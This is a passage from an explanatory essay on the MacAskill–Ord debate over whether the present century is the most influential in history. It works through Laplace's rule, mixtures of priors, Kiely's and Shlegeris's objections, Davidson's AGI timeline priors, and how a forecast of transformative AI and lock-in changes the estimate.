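MacAskill replied that it seemed extraordinary to him that almost everything about the fate of the universe gets decided at one point in time, that this point is roughly now, and that hardly anyone has noticed. He thought that a prior that makes this seem ordinary must be mistaken somewhere. For simplicity, his specific objections used Laplace's rule and treated lock-in as the decisive event.

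MacAskill first tried the rule on other superlatives, such as "I am the strongest person ever". Under the rule, the first human should be 50% confident in that claim, even if they know that billions of others will probably follow. He thought this was plainly wrong.

The probabilities also fail to add up. Suppose you know that exactly three people will ever live, and each uses Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of being the most influential:

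- The first person's chance is 1/2.
- The second person's chance is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, since the first person must have missed out.
- The third person's chance is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

The three probabilities add up to 6/12 + 2/12 + 1/12 = 9/12, or 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability that the event happens to none of the three. It makes sense to allow for that if the event is a lock-in, but one of the three has to be the most influential, so their probabilities of being the most influential should add up to 1. A uniform prior gives each of them 1/3.

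Ord said he would use the rule when nobody has any idea how many people there will be. The first person is then much more likely than the thousandth to be the strongest ever, because there probably won't be a thousand people. He would also use it when the first such event would prevent any later ones. He wouldn't use it for superlatives in general when the total population is fixed.

Another commenter thought the rule would give silly answers for the hottest day on Earth or the year with the most supernovas. Ord doubted that this objection was decisive. If he had to say where the peak would fall between humanity's first year and its last, he would put extra probability on both ends. But nobody knows when the last year will be, so the extra probability at the end is spread over a very long range of calendar years. Often, the resulting distribution is highest early on and declines steadily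 after that.

### Firsts and mosts

These examples reflect a disagreement about which proposition needs a prior. MacAskill pointed out that spreading probability evenly over one set of possibilities often conflicts with spreading it evenly over another, so nobody should do it for every proposition at once. He chose "I am one of the most influential people ever" partly because he knows how often it is true, since each civilisation has exactly one most influential person, however many people it contains. He also chose it because it is the proposition that matters for deciding what to do, as there might be a future lock-in that only later people can influence.

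One commenter illustrated the difference with the name Steve. The first year in which anyone is called Steve will tend to come early, but the year with the most Steves could come at almost any time. Extinction and lock-in are like the first Steve, while being the most influential century is more like having the most Steves. The commenter still suspected that periods with many firsts would tend to be influential. Another commenter argued that humanity will gradually run out of new things to do, so if some new thing makes a century the most influential, that century will probably be an early one.

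Only part of Ord's 5% therefore carries over to MacAskill's claim, because some decisive events are beyond anyone's control.

In his later chapter, MacAskill draws the Value Lock-In view as a graph of influence over a million years, with a single spike at about the present. He calls this an astonishing claim. A spike is less astonishing if lock-in can happen only once, because the graph will then have one whenever lock-in occurs. Its timing still needs an explanation, and Ord's rule provides one by making early times more likely than late ones.

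### Where the count begins

MacAskill's next objection was that the result depends heavily on when you start counting. He listed six possible starting points but gave no figures. With rough dates, Laplace's rule gives the following chances for the next century:

| Start of the count | Quiet centuries so far | Chance in the next |
|---|---|---|
| Information age | 0.75 | 36% |
| Industrial revolution | 2.5 | 22% |
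| Civilisation | 50 | 1.9% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| The genus *Homo* | 25,000 | 0.004% |
| Mammals | 2 million | 0.00005% |

The last figure is half of MacAskill's own lowest prior for centuries. He accepted that a uniform prior also changes with the starting point, but thought it did so gracefully. The chance of being the funniest person in Scotland is naturally higher than the chance of being the funniest in the world, because the second is a different and harder title to win. With lock-in this century, the event is the same whatever the starting point, so the probability shouldn't change. (Another commenter noted that a uniform prior needs an arbitrary end point as well as a start.)

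Ord conceded that a fuzzy starting point causes trouble for the rule, but replied that it matters much less when you count lives, because populations were so low for so long. This is true of early starting points, since including the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* would add few people compared with the 100 billion since. But starting in the information age would still change the count a lot, because it would leave out the great majority of people who have ever lived.

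A later forum post used the latest starting point of all. Its writer cared only about which *future* century would be the most influential, so he ignored the 2,000 past centuries and restarted the count at zero. Laplace's rule then gives this century a prior of 1/2. The writer is right that a donor choosing between spending and saving can ignore past opportunities. But the quiet centuries are also evidence about how often decisive events happen, and restarting the count discards that evidence. Someone in ancient Rome could have reached the same 1/2 by restarting the count, and so could someone asking about the next decade or the next ten thousand years.

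### Too many possible lock-ins

MacAskill's final worry, the one he was least confident about, was that Laplace's rule gives inconsistent probabilities to general and specific claims. No lock-in of values has happened in 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives the claim that some lock-in happens this century the same probability as each more specific claim, such as a lock-in of hedonistic utilitarian, preference utilitarian, Kantian or fascist values. The general claim covers all the specific ones and more, so they can't all have the same probability. At 5% each, the four specific lock-ins would have a combined probability of 20%, and with 21 rival sets of values the total would pass 100%.

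Ord agreed that this was a real problem. His solution was to estimate, before applying the rule, how long you would expect to wait for a 1/2 chance of the particular event. The wait would be longer for a fascist lock-in than for a lock-in of any kind. This extra step changes the method considerably, because you then use Laplace's rule to update an existing prior as time passes without the event, rather than to set a prior from pure ignorance. Ord thought the resulting curve would have much the same shape, only stretched out, but he wasn't sure.

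Ord also separated two versions of his argument. The modest version is that the prior should fall over time in some way, so nobody can rule out the hinge hypothesis from the prior alone. The stronger version uses Laplace's rule, and Ord described it as more of an illustration, though he usually defaults to that rule. MacAskill was sympathetic to the idea that earlier people are likelier to be influential, but found Ord's curve too extreme. Ord concluded that they now disagreed about how fast the prior should fall. Until they settled that, neither could show whether the prior was too low for the evidence to overcome.

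### Ord's countercharge

Ord thought MacAskill's method proved too much. If extinction or permanent lock-in would give its century a decent chance of being the most influential, and this century has almost no such chance, then it must also have almost no chance of extinction or lock-in. MacAskill would have reached that conclusion without any evidence about weapons, pathogens or computers. Ord compared this to Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who tells physicists they don't need an experiment to choose between theories of the universe because the one with more observers is correct.

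The worked example in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* made Ord more suspicious. Its low prior rests on a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which is compatible with a 50% chance of extinction in the next century. Ord didn't consider this objection decisive, but he thought it showed where the argument was most likely to fail.

MacAskill's corrected claim avoids part of this objection because it is true only if an enormous future lies ahead. Extinction this century would make the claim false, so giving it a low probability no longer implies that extinction is unlikely. The objection still applies to lock-in, which could happen this century and be followed by a vast future. Anyone who gives MacAskill's claim a tiny probability must still think that such a lock-in is very unlikely, or that people now can do very little about it.

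Another commenter argued that history is evidence for a less dogmatic prior than MacAskill's. A prior like his would have given very little chance to humans reaching the Moon within their first million years, or to agriculture leading to the modern world within 10,000 years. Someone else replied that these events hardly support a prior like Ord's, because it would have made them likely to happen much sooner. MacAskill doubted that the Moon landing shows the early centuries were influential, since that would require the landing to matter more for the long-run future than what comes later, which was the point in dispute.

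### Two thousand quiet centuries

One reader asked Ord how likely it was, under his prior, that the most influential century had already passed. Ord answered "quite high" and admitted that this was a problem for his prior but not for MacAskill's.

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through n periods without the event is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1/(n + 1). For 2,000 centuries that is 1 in 2,001, so a decisive event should almost certainly have happened before anyone learned to write. Ord thought this was evidence against the prior but didn't quite rule it out. He added that anyone who suspects the event has already happened, perhaps when the world's great religions and philosophies were forming, should give that possibility extra weight. MacAskill didn't think this helped much, since if lock-in means that everyone from then on has the same values, it clearly hasn't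 happened.

The problem is smaller under the Jeffreys prior, which Ord preferred and which gives 2,000 quiet centuries a chance of about 1 in 79. The size of the problem also depends on how you divide time, as it did for the seismologists. Laplace's rule gives the same quiet stretch a chance of 1 in 201 if you count in millennia and 1 in 200,001 if you count in years. If you count in blocks of five billion lives, there have been only 20 blocks, and the chance is 1 in 21 under Laplace and 1 in 8 under Jeffreys. Ord's 5% barely changes when you divide the same clock into smaller units, so it is more robust than the probability of the quiet stretch, which is the figure that counts against it.

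Still, all of these chances weaken Ord's case to some degree. MacAskill suggested considering many possible starting distributions for p, including some that make a decisive event very rare. The past centuries without a decisive event should then shift belief strongly towards the distributions that make one rare. Ord found this interesting, and accepted that it might make his prior less helpful, or no help at all, when combined with others.

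### The same rule applied to AI

Davidson faces the same problem in his report, but for the arrival of AGI. His definition of AGI also requires that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same work. He asks what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort researchers were putting in and that AGI hadn't arrived.

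By the end of 2020, there had been 64 years without AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of 16 more years without it was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82, or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this answer because, in 1956, the rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and a rule that starts out far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures. The result also depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the chance within ten years falls to 83%, and with monthly trials it rises to 99%.

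He therefore replaces the rule's fixed assumptions with four choices:

1. The first-trial probability is the chance of success at the first attempt.
2. The number of virtual successes, meaning imaginary successes before the count began, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. It is 1 for Laplace and 0.5 for Jeffreys.
3. The start time is the date before which failure says very little about later chances.
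4. A trial can be a year, a given percentage increase in the work researchers have done, or a given percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems.

If the probability of success on the first trial is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the probability of success after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Setting N to 2 gives both of Ord's rules.

The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson chose it by looking at comparable efforts, such as technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 examples of successful research and development, with a median completion time of 75 years. He settled on 1/300 for a year of AI research, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, though he thought all the arguments for these figures were fairly weak. If each calendar year since 1956 counts as a trial, 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI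 by 2036. The chance rises to 8% if trials are measured by researchers' work and 15% if they are measured by computing power, because he expected both to grow quickly, which would mean more trials each year.

His overall estimates combine these approaches and leave some probability that AGI is impossible:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (one year) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
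| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of the report, puts the central estimates for AGI at about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050. Davidson published his estimates in March 2021 as priors, for people to update with other evidence. They don't take into account how close AI systems are to AGI, which some people consider the most important evidence. At the time he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were still nowhere near AGI. The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but two of his conclusions don't depend on them: that decades of failure to build AGI are only weak evidence that it is far off, and that anyone who gives it a very low probability must have expected from the start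 that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson also faced MacAskill's worry about starting dates. If the count begins in ancient times, the simple model makes AGI as likely in any year of antiquity as today. Epoch AI explains that he gave early years less weight, according to the world's population or economic growth at the time. Weighting years by population is very close to Ord's clock based on lives.

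Davidson's formula also shows how much Ord's 5% depends on the probability assigned to the first trial. If history is divided into 20 blocks of five billion lives, Laplace's rule gives the first block a 1/2 chance of containing a decisive event. After 20 blocks without one, it gives the next block a 1/22 chance, or 4.5%. If you would instead have expected to wait 100 blocks, or 500 billion lives, for an even chance of a decisive event, the formula gives 1/121, or 0.8%. With a wait of 1,000 blocks, it gives about 0.1%.

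Twenty quiet blocks have an 83% chance if the expected wait is 100 blocks and a 1 in 21 chance under Laplace's rule, so the quiet past favours the longer wait by a factor of 17.5. Ord proposed solving the problem of too many lock-ins by choosing a waiting time for each kind of event, but he never chose one for the events behind his 5%.

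## Does uncertainty about how long civilisation lasts raise the prior?

MacAskill's 1/n rule gives a prior only if you know n, the number of centuries civilisation will last. William Kiely, commenting under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, proposed a way to use the rule without knowing n. You take each possible length, multiply its probability by 1/n, and add up the results:

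prior = P(1 century) × 1 + P(2 centuries) × 1/2 + P(3 centuries) × 1/3 + …

Kiely compares this century only with future ones, so the first term is the probability that this century is the last, in which case there are no later centuries to compare it with. The prior can't be lower than this term, so if you give extinction this century a probability of 1%, your prior for this being the most influential century from now on must be at least 1%. MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000 would require the risk of extinction this century to be no higher than 1 in 100,000, and Kiely thought the real risk was well above that.

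### Two worked cases

In Kiely's first case, the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, for up to 1,000 centuries. There is a 1% chance that this century is the last. There is a 0.99% chance that civilisation lasts exactly two centuries, which gives ours a half share, and a 0.98% chance that it lasts exactly three, which gives ours a third. The sum begins

1% + 0.495% + 0.327% + 0.243% + …

and comes to 4.65%. Most of this total comes from short futures. Civilisation has less than a 10% chance of ending within ten centuries, but those futures contribute 2.86 of the 4.65 percentage points.

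In the second case, there is a 10% risk of extinction this century. If civilisation survives, it is perfectly safe until it ends in century 1,000. Only two lengths are possible, so the sum has two terms:

10% × 1 + 90% × 1/1,000 = 10% + 0.09% = 10.09%

MacAskill's original method averaged the possible lengths of civilisation and took one over the average. In the second case, the average length is about 900 centuries, which gives a prior of 0.111%, or 1.11% if only the first tenth of history counts. Both figures must be too low, because they are below the 10% chance that there are no later centuries at all. The method underestimates the prior because the average length depends mostly on the long future, while the chance of being the most influential century comes mostly from the short one.

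The effect of this uncertainty depends on how much the possible lengths vary. If the risk per century is a constant r and nothing else limits how long civilisation lasts, Kiely's sum equals r/(1 − r) × ln(1/r). The 4.65% in the table is Kiely's figure, and the other priors are calculated from this formula.

| Risk per century | Average length | One over the average | Kiely's method |
|---|---|---|---|
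| 10% | 10 centuries | 10% | 25.6% |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 1% | 4.65% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 0.1% | 0.69% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 0.01% | 0.09% |

With a constant risk, averaging first makes the prior too low by a factor of three to nine. In the second case, where civilisation either ends at once or lasts a very long time, the factor is 91. MacAskill's example was of this type, since it combined a tiny chance of lasting a trillion years with a large chance of ending much sooner.

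Kiely also pointed out that the original priors don't total 100%, as they must because exactly one future century will be the most influential. MacAskill gave the first century a prior of 1 in a million, but his example allowed for as many as 10 billion centuries. If each of them has the same prior, the total is 1,000,000%. Kiely's probabilities do total 100%. In his second case, for example, this century has 10.09% and each of the 999 after it has 0.09%.

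### Putting the past back in

Kiely's figures are much higher than MacAskill's partly because Kiely leaves out past centuries. The hinge hypothesis, as MacAskill defined it, compares this century with every other, including the 2,000 or so that *Homo sapiens* has already lived through. Once those are counted, this century is only one of 2,001 candidates even if civilisation ends during it. The estimate then falls from 4.65% to about 0.05% in the first case and from 10.09% to 0.035% in the second.

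Counting people makes this effect much smaller. Suppose that 100 billion people lived before this century and that each century from now on adds ten billion. If this is the last century, it contains 9.1% of everyone who ever lives, and if 999 more follow, it contains 0.1%. Weighting these shares by 10% and 90% gives a prior of 1.0% in Kiely's second case. A later commenter, who also averaged the reciprocal of the total number of past, present and future people, put the prior for this century at no more than 0.987%. With the same inputs, MacAskill's way of averaging would have given less than 10^-18.

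So the same 10% risk of extinction gives a prior of 10%, 1% or 0.035%, depending on what you compare this century with. The 10% figure suits a donor deciding whether to save, but it isn't an estimate of how likely this is to be the most influential century in all of history.

### Which futures matter

MacAskill accepted the criticism, saying he had "messed up this bit" and should have used the harmonic mean of the possible populations instead of the ordinary average. The harmonic mean of a set of lengths is one divided by the average of their reciprocals. In Kiely's second case it is about 10 centuries, compared with an ordinary average of 900. As MacAskill noted, using it brings the prior close to what it would be if the future were certain to be small.

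But he didn't think this was enough to support the hinge hypothesis. Being the most influential person matters much less in a small population than in a huge one, and people who care about the long-run future care mainly about the second case. He therefore proposed assuming a huge future population and applying the uniform prior within it, which makes the prior tiny again. The combined claim in his March 2020 correction is based on this reasoning.

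Another commenter had a related worry about Kiely's method. If civilisation is about to end and nobody can do much about it, this century ranks first, but extra resources still do very little good. A donor wants to know how much good resources are expected to do in each century, and the probability of ranking first is a poor guide to that. A third participant thought Kiely's prior was basically reasonable for MacAskill's question, but doubted that it was the right question to ask.

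Kiely replied that MacAskill's fallback treats the size of the future as fixed, when it may depend on what people do now. There could be something like a Great Filter ahead, a barrier that few civilisations get past. If people get past it, for example by handing the future over to a benevolent AGI, life might flourish for billions of years, but if they fail, they soon go extinct. People who save their money instead of working on the problem, and then fail, will have lived in a world with a small population. But they had the power to make it a large one, so it is odd to say that their world didn't matter for deciding what to do.

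In his second case, cutting this century's risk from 10% to 9% raises the expected length of civilisation from about 900 centuries to 910. The reduction is valuable because it makes a long future more likely, and someone deciding whether to try for it doesn't know whether their civilisation will last. If you look only at long futures, you leave out the people for whom direct work would have made the difference.

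Kiely is right about this, but his reply doesn't raise the prior for MacAskill's combined claim. In the second case, that claim still has a probability of only 0.09%, because the 1/n rule treats all 1,000 centuries of the long future alike. But all the danger of early extinction in that case falls in the first century. If people can reduce that danger, the first century is an obvious candidate for the most influential, and the combined claim could have a probability as high as 90%. The gap comes entirely from knowing when the danger falls, and MacAskill would count that knowledge as evidence that has to overcome the prior.

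Another commenter suggested that the longest futures will mostly be locked in near their start, since locking in a good future should take far less time than civilisation could last. In that case, spreading the prior over the whole trillion years makes little sense.

### Shlegeris and the first hundred billion

In 2020, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, argued that MacAskill's prior had been aimed at the wrong target. He began with what the original version implied about extinction. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, and this century is no more dangerous than the rest, the risk of extinction this century is about 0.00000009%, or roughly one in a billion. Even if all the danger were packed into one century in a million, the risk in each of those centuries would be only about 0.09%. (Shlegeris gives 0.07%.)

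He thought it made more sense to reason in the other direction, from the dangers we face now to how long civilisation will last, because we know more about the dangers. If nuclear weapons alone carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, and later centuries are equally dangerous, humanity is unlikely to last much beyond a thousand centuries. A uniform level of risk is therefore a reason to expect a short future rather than to think that we are safe today.

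MacAskill replied that he had stated this part of the original argument badly. Shlegeris misread the correction at first, but then agreed that it dealt with the objection.

His main argument still holds after the correction. Suppose the future is vast and about 10% of all the people born so far are alive today. Then living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence for the first should demand almost as much for the second. But we seem to have that evidence, because we can see that humanity hasn't spread beyond one planet. Either the future isn't vast, or we are badly deceived about our position (in a simulation, say), or we are early. If we are early, that already accounts for most of the improbability of living in the most influential century.

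The remaining question is how influential early people tend to be. Shlegeris suggested answering it as if we didn't know when we lived. Early humans were few enough for a volcanic eruption to threaten them all. Much later, if people settle the universe, they will live too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. In between, a civilisation may acquire weapons that could destroy it before it has the technology to protect itself. None of this seems far-fetched, and it would make early times unusually important whether or not we were living in them.

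One reply in the comments illustrates the point with a lottery. Alice has a ticket for a $100 million prize and has checked seven numbers, all of them winners. She wonders whether giving the prize away would reduce the risk of human extinction. It was extremely improbable beforehand that she would both win and do a lot of good by donating the prize. But that gives her no reason to demand extraordinary proof that the donation would help, since the improbable part was winning.

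Shlegeris added that the outside view also weakens the case for saving. If money can grow for thousands of years, the people who invest first have far better opportunities than nearly everyone who comes later. A prior that gives us almost no chance of being unusually influential should therefore also make us doubt that we can influence the distant future by investing.

### Working it out with 10^100 people

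MacAskill still preferred to treat earliness as evidence instead of building it into the prior. A commenter worked through an example in which the two routes lead to the same place. Suppose that 10^100 people will ever live, and pick one at random:

1. The chance of being among the ten billion most influential is 10^10/10^100, or 10^-90.
2. The chance of being among the 100 billion earliest is 10^11/10^100, or 10^-89.
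3. By Bayes' rule, an early person's chance of being among the most influential is the chance that one of the most influential people is early, multiplied by 10^-90 and divided by 10^-89.

The huge numbers cancel and leave a factor of one tenth. If all of the most influential people are early, an early person has a 10% chance of being one of them. If we expect only a fifth of them to be early, the chance is 2%. The results would be the same whether there were 10^50 people in total or 10^30.

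MacAskill called this "exactly right". He still found it useful to estimate how many of the most influential people are early, because the chance of an early lock-in favours early people while growing knowledge favours later ones. He agreed that our being early calls for an enormous update, though a smaller one than Ord would make. He would also count the experiences of all conscious beings, not only humans, which would make us look less early.

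He was struck that the update from earliness is far larger than the update from any argument about when AGI will arrive. Another participant thought this was an illusion. Neutrinos vastly outnumber humans, so you could say that learning you aren't a neutrino has affected your views about AI more than anything you have learned about AI, but you never needed to think about neutrinos. On this view, the number of people in a future galactic civilisation is just as irrelevant, because doubling it doesn't change how many people are in our position.

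This seems to merely restate Shlegeris's point, but in practice it means that if the size of the future cancels out, the probability of a lock-in this century has to come from evidence about this century.

### Is it too lucky to be early?

Some commenters thought the early-history argument needed more scrutiny than this. One told Ord that even if it isn't strange for early times to be influential, MacAskill could still object that it is very strange to find yourself living in one. The commenter saw three possible explanations: we have been extremely lucky, we aren't really early (because the future is short or we are in a simulation), or early people don't have much influence. Since the second and third are fairly plausible, we don't have to conclude that we were lucky.

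Ord denied that he had assumed we are early. His prior matches a version of the doomsday argument associated with Richard Gott, in which we have an x% chance of being in the first x% of all people, for every x. On this prior, the median number of people still to come is about 100 billion, the same as the number who have lived so far, and the chance that we are in the first millionth is only one in a million.

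The commenter replied that Ord's prior made high influence probable only by making a short future likely. If the future is long, the commenter argued, the probability of high influence is still tiny, so the prior gives little support to people trying to protect a long future.

Ord once had the same intuition but changed his mind because of the mathematics. Gott's assumption implies a 1/k chance that the total number of people who will ever live is at least k times the number so far. Larger futures are less likely, but they contain so many more people that each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the expected total, which is therefore infinite.

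The commenter noticed that this resembles the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble pays 2^k with probability 1/2^k for every positive whole number k. Each prize adds 1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. But if the prizes are 1.99^k, the total is only 199. Ord conceded that his result might be just as fragile. With a ceiling of 10^100 people, the expected total is only about 200 times the number who have lived so far, or 20 trillion. The commenter also doubted that Gott's rule should be called a prior, because it gives the chance of being early if the population has a certain size, and you still need a prior over the sizes.

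### Mixing the priors

Nobody in these exchanges showed that one model is correct, which is a reason to give weight to several. Ord made this point in his first reply to MacAskill. He said that someone unsure which of the two priors to use should end up with a substantial probability for the hinge hypothesis, as long as they give Ord's prior real weight.

One commenter (name missing from the surviving thread) preferred a weighted average of simple models of how influence changes through history. The models were a flat line, steady rises and falls, and curves with a single peak or trough, usually near one end. Assuming a big future, the commenter's first guess was a 20% chance that the most influential moment is in the past and a 1% chance that it falls in the next ten centuries. These rose to over 50% and 2% after allowing that early people can influence later ones. Spread evenly, the 1%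 to 2% for the next ten centuries is 0.1% to 0.2% per century, at the low end of MacAskill's range.

In the discussion with Shlegeris, the commenter who had done the 10^100 calculation suggested giving 30% of the weight to a uniform prior, 40% to curves that decline at various speeds and 30% to other shapes, including some in which the last person alive is especially likely to be the most influential. MacAskill strongly agreed that using a single simple function was overconfident. He thought it really important that, under a mixture of priors, early people are no longer extremely unlikely to be the most influential.

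A mixture of just two priors shows why. Neither philosopher published the figures that follow, which combine Ord's 5% with MacAskill's 1 in 100,000. With 10% of the weight on Ord's:

10% × 5% + 90% × 0.001% = 0.5% + 0.0009% = 0.5009%

Ord's prior contributes almost all of the result. Replacing MacAskill's figure with one in a trillion would still give 0.5%. Keeping the mixture down to 1 in 10,000 would require giving Ord's prior a weight of less than 0.2%.

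However, this takes for granted that the weights already reflect what history has shown. Laplace's rule gives 20 quiet blocks of five billion lives a chance of only 1 in 21, so a person who chose the weights before looking at the past has to adjust them. A model that spreads the event evenly over 100,000 periods makes 20 quiet blocks almost certain. Starting from equal weights, the odds on Ord's model fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 21, which is a weight of 1/22, or 4.5%. The mixture then gives

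4.5% × 5% + 95.5% × 0.001% = 0.23%

instead of 2.5%. The table does the same for other weights.

| Weight on Ord's prior | If the weight already allows for the quiet past | If you chose it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

Ord told MacAskill that he had been assuming the weights were chosen afterwards, but that choosing them beforehand might be better. Choosing them beforehand is cleaner, because you can see what the past has contributed, but it also makes the answer depend on how you divide up history. With 100 blocks of a billion lives, equal weights give about 0.05% instead of 0.23%. The Jeffreys version starts at 2.5% but makes the quiet past less surprising, and it gives 0.28% with the original 20 blocks. Ord's lower prior therefore gives a slightly higher figure in the mixture than his higher one.

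## How does a forecast of transformative AI enter the calculation?

MacAskill and Ord argued about a prior that doesn't mention AI. To bring in a forecast of AI, you divide the future into cases, according to whether transformative AI arrives this century and whether it leads to lock-in. You then estimate the chance of the hinge hypothesis in each case, weight it by the probability of that case, and add up the results:

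P(hinge) = P(AI) × P(lock-in, given AI) × P(hinge, given AI and lock-in)

\+ P(AI) × P(no lock-in, given AI) × P(hinge, given AI without lock-in)

\+ P(no AI) × P(hinge, given no AI)

The last factor in the first line is the *hinge share*, the probability that this century is the most influential if AI arrives during it and brings lock-in. The calculation applies the law of total probability, though neither MacAskill nor Ord wrote it out this way in 2019.

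Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving this century, gives lock-in a 30% chance if it does, and sets the hinge share at 0.5. The first line is then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6%. These inputs are illustrative, and so is the 1% the table uses for the other two cases.

| Case | Probability | Chance of the hinge in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with lock-in | 12% | 50% | 6% |
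| AI without lock-in | 28% | 1% | 0.28% |
| No AI this century | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.88% |

The second case includes worlds where AI transforms the economy but leaves the long-run future open, and worlds where AI helps someone design a pathogen that kills everyone, unless you count extinction as lock-in. The third case includes nuclear war and ways of fixing the values of later generations without AI, such as the genetic engineering and advanced brainwashing that *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* mentions. These cases add less than one percentage point here. But someone who thinks nuclear or biological weapons are the main danger might put the chance of a hinge without AI at 10%, and the third case would then contribute as much as the first.

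The lock-in probability must be conditional on AI arriving. The forecaster puts the overall chance of an AI lock-in at 12%. Using that figure instead of the 30% would give 0.4 × 0.12 × 0.5 = 2.4%, which counts the doubt about AI twice.

### Weighting by the forecast

Someone who finds a forecast convincing may start to reason as if AI were certain to arrive. In the example, this raises the answer from 6.88% to 15.7%, which is what the forecaster should believe *after* AI has arrived but before anyone knows whether it will bring lock-in. Today's estimate has to average over both possibilities:

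40% × 15.7% + 60% × 1% = 6.88%

The estimate rises in proportion to the forecast probability of transformative AI. Doubling that probability from 20% to 40% doubles the estimate in the first line from 3% to 6%, and a probability of 100% would raise it to 15%. The estimate can exceed 15% only if the lock-in probability or the hinge share is higher.

The opposite mistake is to multiply the 6% by MacAskill's prior of 1 in 100,000. The 6% is already a probability for the hinge hypothesis, so any general reason for doubt has to be reflected in the inputs used to calculate it.

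### The number of centuries cancels

The tiny prior affects one of those inputs much more than the others. Suppose that civilisation lasts for n centuries, that transformative AI first arrives in exactly one of them, and that exactly one is the most influential. Before you look at any evidence, our century has a 1/n chance of being each. Let q be the probability that the century of AI and the most influential century are the same one. By Bayes' rule:

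P(hinge, given AI now) = P(AI now, given hinge) × P(hinge) ÷ P(AI now)

= q × 1/n ÷ 1/n = q

The result is q whether civilisation lasts a thousand centuries or ten billion. The commenter who worked through the example with 10^100 people used the same algebra, with being early in place of AI.

If q is 15% and civilisation lasts a million centuries, a 40% chance of AI this century gives the hinge hypothesis a probability of 6.00005%. (The last digits come from the chance that this century is the most influential without being the century of AI.) If only the chance of AI this century changes, from 40% to 1 in a million, the probability of the hinge hypothesis falls to 1 in a million, which is the uniform prior.

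If civilisation might never build transformative AI, you have to divide q by the chance that it ever does, but n still cancels.

However, q could depend on n, because a longer future has more centuries that might matter more than the century of AI. If civilisation goes through ten upheavals on the scale of AI, and each is equally likely to contain the most influential century, q is 10%. If the number of upheavals keeps growing with the length of the future, q keeps shrinking and the tiny prior returns. Lock-in prevents this, because later events can't change what is already settled. A sceptic can therefore still doubt that AI would make this century the most influential, but needs a reason other than the number of future centuries to doubt lock-in or the hinge share.

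A prior of 1 in 100,000 for AI arriving this century is also hard to defend, because people invented programmable computers less than a hundred years ago. If AI will follow computers within ten centuries, and each of the ten is equally likely, our century has a 1 in 10 chance. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of 11,111, the same factor that seemed hopeless to get from informal arguments. Here it comes mostly from the date of an invention and a guess about how long the next step takes. With a guess of 1,000 centuries, the chance would be 1 in 1,000.

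Carl Shulman made this point more generally in the comments on the 2019 post. He would spread the chance of lock-in over levels of technology more than over calendar years. The chance rises as a civilisation nears the ability to make itself permanently stable, then falls because an earlier lock-in or extinction has probably prevented any later one. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 every year, the world would almost certainly reach a stable state within a million years, so most of the trillion years in MacAskill's original example would have almost no chance of containing the lock-in. MacAskill called the comment really important and said he should have included these considerations among his outside-view arguments.

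### What an overall estimate of 1% allows

The second and third lines of the formula can't be negative, so the first line can't be larger than the total. This limits how likely AI with lock-in can be:

P(AI with lock-in) ≤ P(hinge) ÷ hinge share

Someone who assigns the hinge hypothesis a probability of 1%, with a hinge share of 0.5, can therefore assign at most 2% to AI with lock-in. If they also think lock-in has a 30% chance of happening once AI arrives, they can assign at most 6.7% to AI arriving this century.

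| Overall probability of the hinge | Hinge share 0.1 | Hinge share 0.5 | Hinge share 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | no limit | 20% | 11% |

The cells give the highest possible probability for AI with lock-in. The true limit is lower if the other two cases contribute anything.

Neither philosopher published this inequality, but each used one direction of the reasoning behind it. MacAskill reasoned from the total to the story about AI. In the fast-takeoff story associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AGI quickly becomes superintelligent, and the rest of history follows either its values or those of whoever controls it. This would make the century of AGI the decisive one. MacAskill wrote in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that anyone who finds it hard to believe that we live at the most influential time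 ever has to reject that story. (This is *modus tollens*: if a story implies something false, the story is false too.)

Ord's charge that the prior proves too much runs the other way, from the chance of lock-in to doubts about the prior.

The inequality shows only that some beliefs are inconsistent with each other, so you have to decide which one to give up. Ord's choice seems better because MacAskill called his own range made-up and unstable, which makes it a weak basis for rejecting a claim that people can investigate directly. The fast-takeoff story may well be wrong, but the case against it should rest on evidence about AI.

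The other way to reconcile the numbers is to assign a low hinge share. Someone who gives AI with lock-in a 12% chance can keep the overall probability at 1% if the hinge share is no higher than 8.3%. But MacAskill would find such a low share hard to defend. A lock-in this century would rule out most later centuries as the most influential, and his argument that influence has been rising until now counts against earlier centuries.

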